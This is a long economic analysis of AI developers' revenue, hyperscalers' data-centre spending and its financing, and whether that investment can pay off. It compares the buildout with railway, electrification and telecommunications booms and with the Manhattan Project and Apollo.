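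Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that open-weight models are pushing down the price of inference by 30 to 50 percent a year. For revenue to stay level, customers have to use 43 percent more each year if prices fall 30 percent, and twice as much if they fall 50 percent. Even the faster of these declines is much slower than the 47 percent a quarter that Epoch AI found for a fixed level of performance. Many customers probably don't get the full benefit of that steeper decline, because they keep moving to newer models instead of buying last year's performance at a discount. A developer can keep its prices up this way as long as its new models are worth the extra money.

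A disappointing model can hurt a developer's sales within weeks. The *Wall Street Journal* report attributed OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was gaining market share around the same time, and Amazon released its first open model in early December.

Anthropic had gone through something similar a few months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower third quarter to users' dislike of several Opus models, problems with how long its Fable model retains customers' data, and OpenAI's impressive rival model, Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer.

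Customers may have been moving between the two companies. OpenAI's run rate grew 77 percent in the quarter when Anthropic's growth slowed. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose 14 percent while OpenAI's stopped growing. The companies measure revenue differently and other things changed too, so this evidence is only suggestive. If customers were switching, part of one developer's growth came from the other rather than from new demand for AI, and adding both companies' best quarters together would overstate the market.

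A business that switches AI models may have to rewrite its instructions and retest its software. Yet many companies already use models from several developers, so they can easily shift some of their work from one to another. Few contracts prevent them from doing so. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment, while the company itself has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

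### How long the growth can last

In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly. Some slowdown is nearly certain, because another twelvefold increase would bring revenue to about $208 billion a quarter, or more than $800 billion a year. A 3 percent productivity gain would be worth only about $480 billion a year to American employers.

How soon growth will slow is much less clear. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the slower third quarter the biggest open question about the company's finances. Demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figure supports his prediction so far. But that is only one month's figure, and Anthropic's formula scales one month's usage up to about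 a year.

The accounts would do more to settle this if they separated price from volume. Developers charge mostly by the *token*, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it sells, what it earns on each or what each costs to produce. It also doesn't say how much of its contracted computing capacity it is using.

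Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 and serving costs of $50. The next year it sells four times as many tokens at half the price, so revenue doubles to $200. If the cost of producing a token also halves, serving costs rise to $100 and the profit on serving customers doubles from $50 to $100. If the cost per token falls by only a fifth, serving costs rise to $160 and the profit shrinks to $40. Because revenue is the same in both cases, an investor who sees only revenue can't tell a healthy business from one whose price cuts increase sales but reduce profit.

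Anthropic's reported profits may also become harder to interpret. The company used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. Now it increasingly leases the equipment, which accounting rules treat more like an investment, spreading the cost over several years. Profits before and after the change won't be directly comparable, and later profits will depend partly on how long Anthropic assumes the equipment will last.

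Even AI companies' managers, who can see usage every day, have predicted earnings poorly. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. For the second quarter of 2026, it projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, and it beat both, earning $974 million. Augment notes that Anthropic also warned that later quarters might not be profitable, and the next one wasn't. OpenAI fell about 20 percent short of its own expectations. Outsiders working from quarterly accounts should expect errors at least that large over a few months, and much larger ones over the years a data center takes to pay for itself.

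## What has been invested and the revenue it needs

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle own most of the data centers that AI developers use. Their combined capital expenditure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and it will roughly double in 2026. To pay off, that spending will have to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but customers currently pay far less than that for AI.

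### Spending so far and forecasts for 2027

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' spending from their financial filings. The table's last column gives four of the companies' forecasts as of late October, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

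| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | About 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | About 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| **Total** | **155** | **150** | **226** | **381** | **755** | **720–740 without Oracle** |

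The totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 75 percent of the 2026 spending is for AI. But the table leaves out xAI and four smaller data center companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The columns also mix slightly different periods, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

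Forecasts for 2027 range from $1.1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, mainly because they cover different companies. Wachter and Wachter add up estimates for the same five. Goldman Sachs also counts five American companies, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies instead, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

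| Forecaster | Companies counted | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June | Five American | $1.09 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings, August | The same five and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, September | Five American | $1.2 trillion |
| TrendForce, October | The same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | Over $1.5 trillion |

A forecast's date also matters, because forecasters have kept raising their numbers. Earlier in 2026, S&P did not expect five companies' spending to reach $1 trillion a year until 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). Some of the increase will buy no extra computing power. TrendForce's forecast reflects higher component prices as well as more servers, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

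### The effect on the American economy

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' spending equaled 0.6 percent of American GDP in 2022 and 1.2 percent in 2025, and will equal 2.4 percent in 2026, well above the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. As a share of all private investment in buildings, equipment and software, their spending rises from 3.3 percent in 2022 to 13.7 percent in 2026. If the 2027 estimate is right, it will reach 3.4 percent of GDP and 19.2 percent of private investment that year.

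These ratios compare worldwide spending with US GDP. According to most of the estimates consulted in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), only about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If the five companies spent half their money there, the 2026 share of GDP would be 1.2 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

Other companies also build data centers in the United States. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses national statistics that cover all of them, and finds that spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment is now about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Companies would have bought some of this equipment without an AI boom, so Furman, an economist at Harvard, looks only at spending above the 2015–2022 trend. This additional spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter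 of 2026.

Even so, Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, including about 90 percent of the computers. Imports add nothing to American output, so about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 does not count toward GDP. The boom in share prices raised GDP by about the same amount as the buildout, because people who feel richer spend more. Furman got these figures from a large model that the Federal Reserve uses, and warns that it is only one model. He also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

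A year earlier, Furman had calculated that the economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centers and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation subtracts all the investment, including the imported part, and assumes nothing would have replaced it. His much smaller 2026 estimate allows for imports and replacement spending, so it is a better guide to what would happen if the spending stopped. If share prices also lost their AI gains, growth in Furman's model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year, which is far from a recession. A sharp fall in share prices could do more damage than the model allows for.

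### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the five companies could pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects their capital expenditure to exceed that cash for the first time in 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so by the second quarter, though the companies were still extremely profitable.

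A company can be profitable and still short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. Suppose a company earns $60 this year before equipment costs and buys a $100 server that will last five years. It subtracts $20, a fifth of the price, from this year's earnings and reports a $40 profit. But it has paid the full $100, which is $40 more than it earned, so it has to cover the shortfall from savings or investors.

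The five companies have borrowed much of this money. FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt grew from 9 percent of their capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32 percent in the year to mid-2026. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies have also started selling shares, and Alphabet raised $84.75 billion that way in June 2026.

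Another large source is *private credit*, in which investment funds lend directly to companies or projects. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers will need about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, more than half from outside investors. About 40 percent of the total would be debt. Private credit funds would supply roughly $800 billion, compared with $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds.

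Many of these loans each finance a single data center. Meta sold 80 percent of Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt data center, and rents the building back. Xu reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* that a company created for the project borrowed $27 billion against about $30 billion of assets. Because Meta owns only a minority stake, the debt stays off its balance sheet. Meta has five consecutive four-year leases, and if it doesn't renew, it has to pay under a guarantee of the building's value.

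If Hyperion's assets lost 10 percent of their value, the owners would lose the $3 billion they put in, and the lenders would bear any further loss. The project's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a 13 percent fall in income would leave just enough to make them. Meta's rent makes such a fall unlikely during a lease, so the lenders' main risk is that Meta leaves after four or eight years and pays less under its guarantee than the building has lost in value.

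### A circular deal, step by step

Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Carpinelli and colleagues list several examples, including the more than $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which works like this:

1. Amazon pays cash for a stake in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic rents computing power, largely from Amazon. It has also committed to use 5 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
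3. Amazon records the rent as cloud revenue and can show its shareholders a large contract for future sales.
4. Amazon builds more data centers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of $285 billion for Amazon's 2027 spending partly on this commitment and on a 2-gigawatt one from OpenAI.
5. With more computing power, Anthropic can sell more. If that raises its valuation, Amazon's stake gains value too.

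Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs $41 billion. At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost about $205 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026.

Such a deal risks creating revenue without any outside customers. If Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent it all on Amazon's computing, Amazon would report $10 billion of sales that it had paid for itself. Anthropic is past that stage because its customers pay more than enough to cover its computing bill. In the first nine months of 2026, it had $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.9 billion on computing.

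OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look more circular. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, more than OpenAI's entire revenue of $13.07 billion. At least part of that money must therefore have come from OpenAI's investors, who included Microsoft.

Even when outside customers pay, these deals concentrate risk. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Amazon would lose rent and the value of its stake at the same time, and it would own data centers it had built largely for one tenant.

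### Commitments and warnings

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes reports when the payments fall due:

- $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026,
- about $381 billion from then until the end of 2030, and
- about $449 billion later, nearly all of it between 2031 and 2045.

The first year's payments are slightly less than Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion. From late 2027 through 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58 percent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, or two and a half times its current run rate. That would be slow growth for Anthropic, but some of the contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. It will probably also sign more contracts.

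Hyperscalers have made similar promises. Microsoft's leases on buildings and equipment that it hasn't started using grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Besides debt, this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, some of which may never require a payment.

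S&P expects all six companies it follows to have negative *free operating cash flow* in 2026 and 2027, meaning they will spend more on capital than their operations bring in. It doesn't expect a recovery until 2029, according to Channelwise. Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) adds that S&P sees 2028 as a possible turning point, when revenue may grow faster and capital expenditure more slowly. S&P was too optimistic in its report from earlier in the year, when it expected the recovery to begin in 2027 or 2028.

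Oracle is the weakest of the five. S&P lowered its credit rating in July 2026 and admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle's AI business would cost. Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, more than the $60 billion S&P had expected. PPC Land reports that S&P now expects a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion that year.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It credits AI investment with supporting global growth and doesn't predict a crash, but it suggests the demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world. That would raise the return investors require, and so the revenue data centers have to earn.

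### The payback test

Each year, a data center has to earn enough to cover the value its equipment loses, its running costs, and the return its investors require. Economists call the lost value and the required return together the *user cost of capital*. Wachter and Wachter use it to work out how much a profit-seeking company would invest, and it can also be used to check whether an investment is paying off.

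Take the $755 billion that the five companies were expected to spend in 2026. Suppose the assets last four years and investors want 15 percent a year:

- Depreciation: $755 billion ÷ 4 = $189 billion a year.
- Required return: 15 percent of $755 billion = $113 billion a year.
- Total: about $302 billion a year, before running costs.

This is the amount needed every year if the companies keep replacing equipment as it wears out. If they bought the equipment once and never replaced it, their investment would shrink as the equipment wore out, and so would the return on it. Equal payments of about $264 billion a year for four years would then be enough.

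Nobody knows how long AI chips will stay useful. They may run for six years but lose customers to newer chips after three. Buildings and power connections, which are about a third of the cost of a campus, last much longer. The last row of the table is based on an assumed life of four years for the hardware and twenty for the rest.

| How long the assets last | 10% return | 15% return | 20% return |
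|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $327 billion | $365 billion | $403 billion |
| 4 years | $264 billion | $302 billion | $340 billion |
| 6 years | $201 billion | $239 billion | $277 billion |
| Hardware 4 years, the rest 20 | $214 billion | $252 billion | $289 billion |

Extending the chips' life from three years to six saves more than cutting the required return from 20 percent to 10, so an investor's view of these data centers depends heavily on how fast chips become obsolete.

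Electricity adds little to the cost. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt campus running at full power would use about $600 million of electricity a year. The $755 billion would buy about 18 such campuses, with a combined electricity bill of $11 billion a year. Staff and maintenance cost extra, but most of the expense is equipment.

Goldman Sachs' analysts reached a similar total, estimating that the hyperscalers will need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The match is partly a coincidence, because breaking even is an easier target than earning 15 percent.

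The calculation so far covers only one year's spending. If a quarter of the assets wear out each year, then at the end of 2026 the five companies would still own about $1.17 trillion of what they have bought since the start of 2024. If 75 percent of that is for AI, the AI part would have to earn about $350 billion a year. Adding the $1.09 trillion they are expected to spend in 2027 would raise that to about $590 billion a year.

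### How much customers pay

Adding up AI companies' sales overstates AI revenue because it counts the same money more than once. When a customer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays about $58 of it for computing, much of it to Amazon, which spends some of that on chips. Together, the companies' sales total well over $150, although only $100 came from outside the industry. For the payback test, we should count what final customers pay, plus what companies outside the AI industry pay to rent AI computing directly.

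Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of about $50 billion add up to about $131 billion. Hyperscalers also sell AI products and rent computing to other businesses. But Carpinelli and colleagues point out that hyperscalers don't separate AI from the rest of their cloud revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much this adds. Tunguz, an investor, uses a figure of roughly $150 billion for the industry today.

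The owners of data centers need about $350 billion a year and the industry earns perhaps $150 billion, so revenue would have to more than double. The shortfall is larger than that because developers must also cover staff and other costs. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. Together they pay the owners about $90 billion a year, and OpenAI funds part of its share with money from investors.

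Some of the return on AI doesn't appear as AI revenue. Meta and Alphabet use AI to choose which advertisements and videos people see. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $13 billion, or 26 percent, higher than a year earlier. If a third of that increase came from better AI, the AI would be worth about $18 billion a year. Meta doesn't publish such an estimate, and says it expects its AI investments to take longer to pay off than its established business.

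### Why optimists think the gap will close

Some of the gap is due to timing, because much of the 2026 spending is on data centers that haven't opened and so have earned nothing yet. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that new AI data centers pay for themselves quickly at current rents and levels of use. They expect sales from these data centers to add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

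OpenAI's costs give this some support. If hardware lasts four years and buildings last twenty, a 1-gigawatt campus has to earn about $13.7 billion a year to return 15 percent, or $11.6 billion to return 10 percent. OpenAI spent roughly $17 billion on computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. That is $9 billion per gigawatt of year-end capacity, or $14 billion per gigawatt of average capacity. So data center owners may be roughly covering their costs, as long as their tenants can keep paying.

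AI revenue is also growing fast. If it doubled every year from $150 billion, it would reach $600 billion in two years, about what the companies' AI assets will need to earn by the end of 2027. Tunguz calculates that the industry needs 55 percent growth a year to reach $1.35 trillion in five years. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are growing at 37 to 82 percent, but those figures include ordinary computing and the rent that AI developers pay, so the comparison makes the target look easier to reach than it is.

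Better software would also help. St. Amant and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, sorted requests to AI models by length so that short ones no longer waited behind long ones. In one busy hour of real traffic, this halved the number of chips needed. A company that can serve twice as many customers with the same chips can halve its prices and still earn the same revenue.

### Why pessimists think it won't

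The revenue needed rises as companies keep building. If the five companies spent $1.09 trillion every year from 2027 on, their assets would grow to about $4.4 trillion and level off there, because a quarter of the assets would then equal a year's purchases. The AI portion of those assets would have to earn about $1.3 trillion a year, nearly nine times what the industry earns now.

The asset manager PIMCO calculates that to earn $1.2 trillion a year from subscriptions at $20 a month, the AI industry would need 4.9 billion users, more than half the people in the world. PIMCO recognizes that software agents and businesses could make up much of the demand. Anthropic already earns most of its money from usage fees, so counting subscribers makes the target look less reachable than it is.

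The value of AI to employers is a more serious limit. A 3 percent productivity gain would be worth $480 billion a year to American employers. Sellers would have to capture 73 percent of that to earn even the $350 billion needed for assets bought by the end of 2026, and they rarely keep that much. The industry therefore can't reach its target just by selling American companies a modest improvement in office work.

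Falling prices make the problem harder, because much of the cost of serving customers is hardware the companies have already bought. St. Amant and colleagues also think investors may be near the limit of the risk they will accept, which would make new capital more expensive.

Forecasts of when the investment will pay off have quickly become outdated. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) projected nearly $4 trillion of capital spending and just under $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, with yearly revenue catching up around 2032. On current forecasts, the five hyperscalers alone will spend more than $2.2 trillion between 2025 and 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for the United States also rose, from $8.2 trillion in his March draft to $10.3 trillion in September, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

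Losses would probably be uneven. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They see more danger in speculative data center projects and barely profitable startups than in the largest public companies, which have substantial revenue and high profit margins. Microsoft could survive writing off a year's worth of chips, while the owners of a project that is 90 percent debt could lose their entire investment.

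If too many data centers opened at once, rents could fall far before owners shut any down, because an owner who has already paid for a data center gains from any rent above its running costs. Electricity costs about $600 million a year per gigawatt, less than a twentieth of the $13.7 billion needed for a 15 percent return. The owners and their lenders would take the loss, while any AI developer that still had money could train its next model for much less than it would cost today.

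## Earlier investment booms and state projects

Investors have built far ahead of demand before, in British railways in the 1840s, American railroads after the Civil War, and telecommunications in the late 1990s. To compare those booms with AI, this section divides a year's gross investment in a country's new network by that country's GDP. Gross investment is all spending on the network, including buildings and equipment. It counts replacements as well as additions, whoever paid for them.

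### British railways in the 1840s

British investors had good reason to like railways. A wave of building in the mid-1830s cost about £70 million and eventually paid shareholders more than government bonds did, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). A much larger wave began in 1844.

Buyers of railway shares paid a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and promised the rest for when the company asked for it. Share prices peaked in mid-1845 and then fell for about four years. But the companies kept calling in the promised money, so construction spending rose until 1847, when it reached 7 percent of GDP and half of all investment in Britain (FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*). Spending in 1847 therefore reflected what investors had believed two years earlier. AI developers' purchase commitments could likewise keep construction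 going after investors lose confidence.

The British Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway line, and the companies had built about half of it by the early 1850s. The lines cost more to build and run than expected, and fewer people used them than expected. Individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, put up almost all the money, and many lost heavily. Britain gained the best transport network in the world. In 1855 the *Economist* praised the railways' engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

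Odlyzko compares the total cost to spending $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the American economy of 2012. That is nearly 30 percent of one year's GDP, or roughly 5 percent a year for six years.

### American railroads

People who compare AI with American railroads often say that railroad investment peaked at 6 percent of GDP. Advisor Perspectives (2025) repeats this figure from the analyst Paul Kedrosky, and Tunguz also gives it in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*. But Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts railroad investment during the 1870s boom at 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

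Railroad spending on construction and equipment peaked in 1871 at about $420 million, or 5.5 percent of GDP. It kept falling after the financial panic of 1873, and by 1875 it was a quarter of the 1871 level. Spending averaged about 2.6 percent of GDP over the whole decade. Van Nieuwerburgh gives an average of 2.4 percent for 1865 to 1890.

*The Flow of Money Capital* (Ulmer 1954) reports that railroads in the 1880s raised about half of their capital by selling bonds, 40 percent by selling shares, and only 2 percent from retained profits. In 1894 railroads were behind on the interest on $700 million of bonds. Most of those bonds later recovered, and 57 reorganized companies wrote off only $191 million of shares and bonds between 1884 and 1899. Global Financial Data's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States* puts the return on railroad shares at 8.3 percent a year from 1830 to 2022, including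 dividends. Someone who bought in 1872 would have earned less for years afterward, but American railroad investors as a group did much better than the British investors of the 1840s.

State governments that helped pay for early railroads did badly on their investment. *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, 2017) estimates that each dollar invested before 1860 eventually added $4.20 to GDP. A government would have had to collect about 24 percent of the added GDP in tax to recover its dollar, but taxes were only 4 to 5 percent of GDP at the time.

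ITIF (2020) summarizes a study by Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, who estimate that American GDP in 1890 would have been 25 percent lower without railroads. Unlike earlier estimates, theirs includes the gains when cheap transport let factories expand in places where extra workers and materials produced more than they cost. If they are right, railroads made the economy a third larger, which is about half a percentage point of growth a year over the sixty years after the first lines opened.

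### Electrification and telecommunications

Van Nieuwerburgh puts investment in electrification at an average of 1.1 percent of American GDP from 1905 to 1925. Its peak is hard to establish. Transport, communications and utility companies other than railroads together invested about 2 percent of GDP in 1924, so the power companies alone must have invested less. But factories also had to buy motors and rearrange their machinery, and those costs don't appear in the power companies' accounts.

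Private investors paid for most of electrification, with mixed results. Samuel Insull's group of utility companies, one of the largest, collapsed under its debts in 1932. Electricity took roughly 40 years to spread from the power industry to manufacturing and services, according to research cited by Wachter and Wachter.

The telecommunications boom was shorter. American telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. Wachter and Wachter put the peak at about 1.5 percent, probably because they count more kinds of equipment or more companies. Shareholders and lenders supplied much of the money, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. In 2002 only 2.7 percent of the country's fiber-optic lines were in use. The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, fell 78 percent from its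 peak and took 15 years to recover. Later companies could use the idle fiber cheaply.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The US government built the first atomic bombs and sent astronauts to the moon without hoping for a profit. Writers on AI often use these projects to estimate how much a country might spend on a decisive technology, and Cotra based her ceiling of 1 percent of GDP on them. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) puts the projects' cost at about 1 percent of GDP a year for a few years.

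That is too high. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, less than 1 percent of American GDP in 1944. In its most expensive year it cost about $940 million, or 0.4 percent of GDP, and it averaged about 0.2 percent from 1942 to 1946. Apollo cost just under $3 billion in 1966, also 0.4 percent of GDP, and averaged about 0.2 percent from 1960 to 1973. NASA's entire budget, which paid for much more than Apollo, peaked at about 0.7 percent.

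The 2021 estimate's own figures are evidence against its claim. It puts yearly budgets, scaled to the 2020 economy, at $60 billion for the Manhattan Project and $140 billion for Apollo, or about 0.3 and 0.7 percent of 2020 GDP. The Apollo figure appears to cover NASA's whole budget.

Correcting the ceiling to 0.4 percent would change Cotra's forecast only modestly. With her inputs, spending on one training run would reach the lower ceiling about three years sooner, and from the early 2040s on it would be 60 percent lower. Her uncertainty about the computation needed is far larger, spanning 13 powers of ten.

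A more basic problem is that a project's cost doesn't measure the most its backers would have paid. By Tunguz's figures, the United States spent 37.8 percent of GDP on the Second World War in 1944. A government willing to do that could have spent far more on the atomic bomb if more money would have produced it sooner. The two projects show that a government will spend at least 0.4 percent of GDP on a goal it considers vital, but they don't show the most it would spend.

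### The cases on one scale

The table gives gross investment as a share of GDP in the country where it took place.

| Case | Yearly average | Peak year | Who paid | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–49 | About 5% | 7% (1847) | Individual shareholders | Heavy losses |
| US railroads, 1865–90 | 2.4% | 5.5% (1871) | Buyers of bonds and shares | Many defaults, good long-run returns |
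| Electrification, 1905–25 | 1.1% | Unclear; under 2% for power companies | Mostly private investors | Mixed |
| Telecommunications, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.2–1.5% (2000) | Shareholders and lenders | Heavy losses |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 0.2% | 0.4% (1944) | US government | No profit sought |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 0.2% | 0.4% (1966) | US government | No profit sought |
| AI in the US, 2025–32 | 2.8%, projected | About 1.3% so far (2026) | Hyperscalers and, increasingly, lenders | Unknown |

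On this measure, AI investment is now about as large as telecommunications investment at its peak, and a quarter as large as railroad investment in 1871. The projected average comes from the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, written before he raised his estimate, and it assumes that companies build the data centers they have announced or planned. If they do, AI investment will average a larger share of GDP than any of the American booms did, but a smaller share than British railways did.

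The AI figure is the least comparable in the table because the 1.3 percent is Furman's estimate of spending above the earlier trend, while the other rows count all spending. AI spending is about 2.5 percent on broader measures, but these also count ordinary office computers or data centers in other countries. Apricitas's claim that AI is "dwarfing" the peaks of broadband, electricity and interstate highways is true only on the broader measures.

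A broader definition of the earlier boom can also make it larger than the AI boom. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) compares AI with all business spending on computers and software in the 1990s, not just telecommunications. It finds that the AI boom, at about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025, was only half as large. The mining boom in Australia and the commercial property boom in Japan were each more than five times as large as AI's.

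The older records are weaker still. Johnston and Williamson point out in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-Present* that nobody collected GDP statistics before the 1930s, so economists have had to reconstruct earlier figures. Estimates of British GDP in the 1840s run from £460 million to £600 million. Spending of £42 million would be 9 percent of the lower estimate and 7 percent of the higher. The British spending total also includes land and legal fees, while the American railroad figures leave out land.

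Investments that make up the same share of GDP can also affect an economy differently. In 1847 British railway companies employed about twice as many construction workers as the army had soldiers. Furman estimates that three-quarters of the extra American spending on AI goes to imports.

### Investors' losses and the missing jump in growth

British railways and American telecommunications are the clearest examples of investors losing money on a valuable technology. People wanted to travel by train and use the internet, but companies built more capacity than customers would buy at the prices investors had counted on. Losses aren't inevitable, since British railway investors made money in the 1830s. Wang and Chen also cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return.

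The list of cases is also biased toward booms we remember for leaving something useful behind, such as railways and the internet, so we can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to succeed. In the mid-1820s, by contrast, British investors put £43 million, slightly over 10 percent of a year's GDP, into Latin American mines, loans to foreign governments and similar ventures. By the 1840s, the public regarded that money as almost entirely lost.

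None of the booms brought a jump in growth. Wachter and Wachter report that American GDP per person grew 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, which is only 1.7 percent a year. According to Crestmont Research (2025), GDP per person grew 1.9 percent a year in the 1920s, the same as in the 1900s. It grew 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s, 2.0 percent in the 1990s and 0.9 percent in the 2000s. Wachter and Wachter list a 1.5-fold rise from 1995 to 2005, but that would require growth of 4 percent a year, about twice the Crestmont Research figure for the 1990s.

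Aldasoro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from six booms since the 1970s. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after a boom ended, and they found little evidence of a lasting increase in the following years. The worst slowdown followed the technology boom of the 1990s, the only one of the six built on a new general-purpose technology. But the other five were in oil, mining and property, where there was little reason to expect faster growth to last.

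These comparisons don't show what would have happened without the new technology. Growth might have slowed as the gains from older inventions ran out, and railroads or electricity may have kept it steady. In that case, they would have been worth a great deal even though the growth rate didn't visibly change. But if even railroad spending of 5.5 percent of GDP didn't multiply growth, spending a large share of GDP on AI is weak evidence that AI will.

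### Chips don't last like track

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that track laid in the 1880s was still commercially useful in the 1920s, and that locomotives and other rolling stock lasted 20 to 40 years. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. American railroads in the 1870s lost less than 2 percent a year. At these rates, if all spending stopped, the railroads would keep more than 80 percent of their value after ten years, and the AI equipment about 6 percent.

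Gross investment therefore overstates the lasting capital that AI spending will leave. To maintain a capital stock worth 10 percent of its GDP, a country would spend at most 0.2 percent of GDP a year if the stock were railroad track, but 2.5 percent if it were chips. The spending on chips would add no capacity, yet it would exceed the average share of GDP invested over the whole American railroad boom.

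An AI crash would also leave less behind than the railway and fiber crashes did. Later users could buy cheap computing for only a few years, whereas they could use cheap track or fiber for decades. But a surplus of chips would shrink quickly by itself, so prices might recover sooner. Buildings and power connections would last longer and could serve newer chips.

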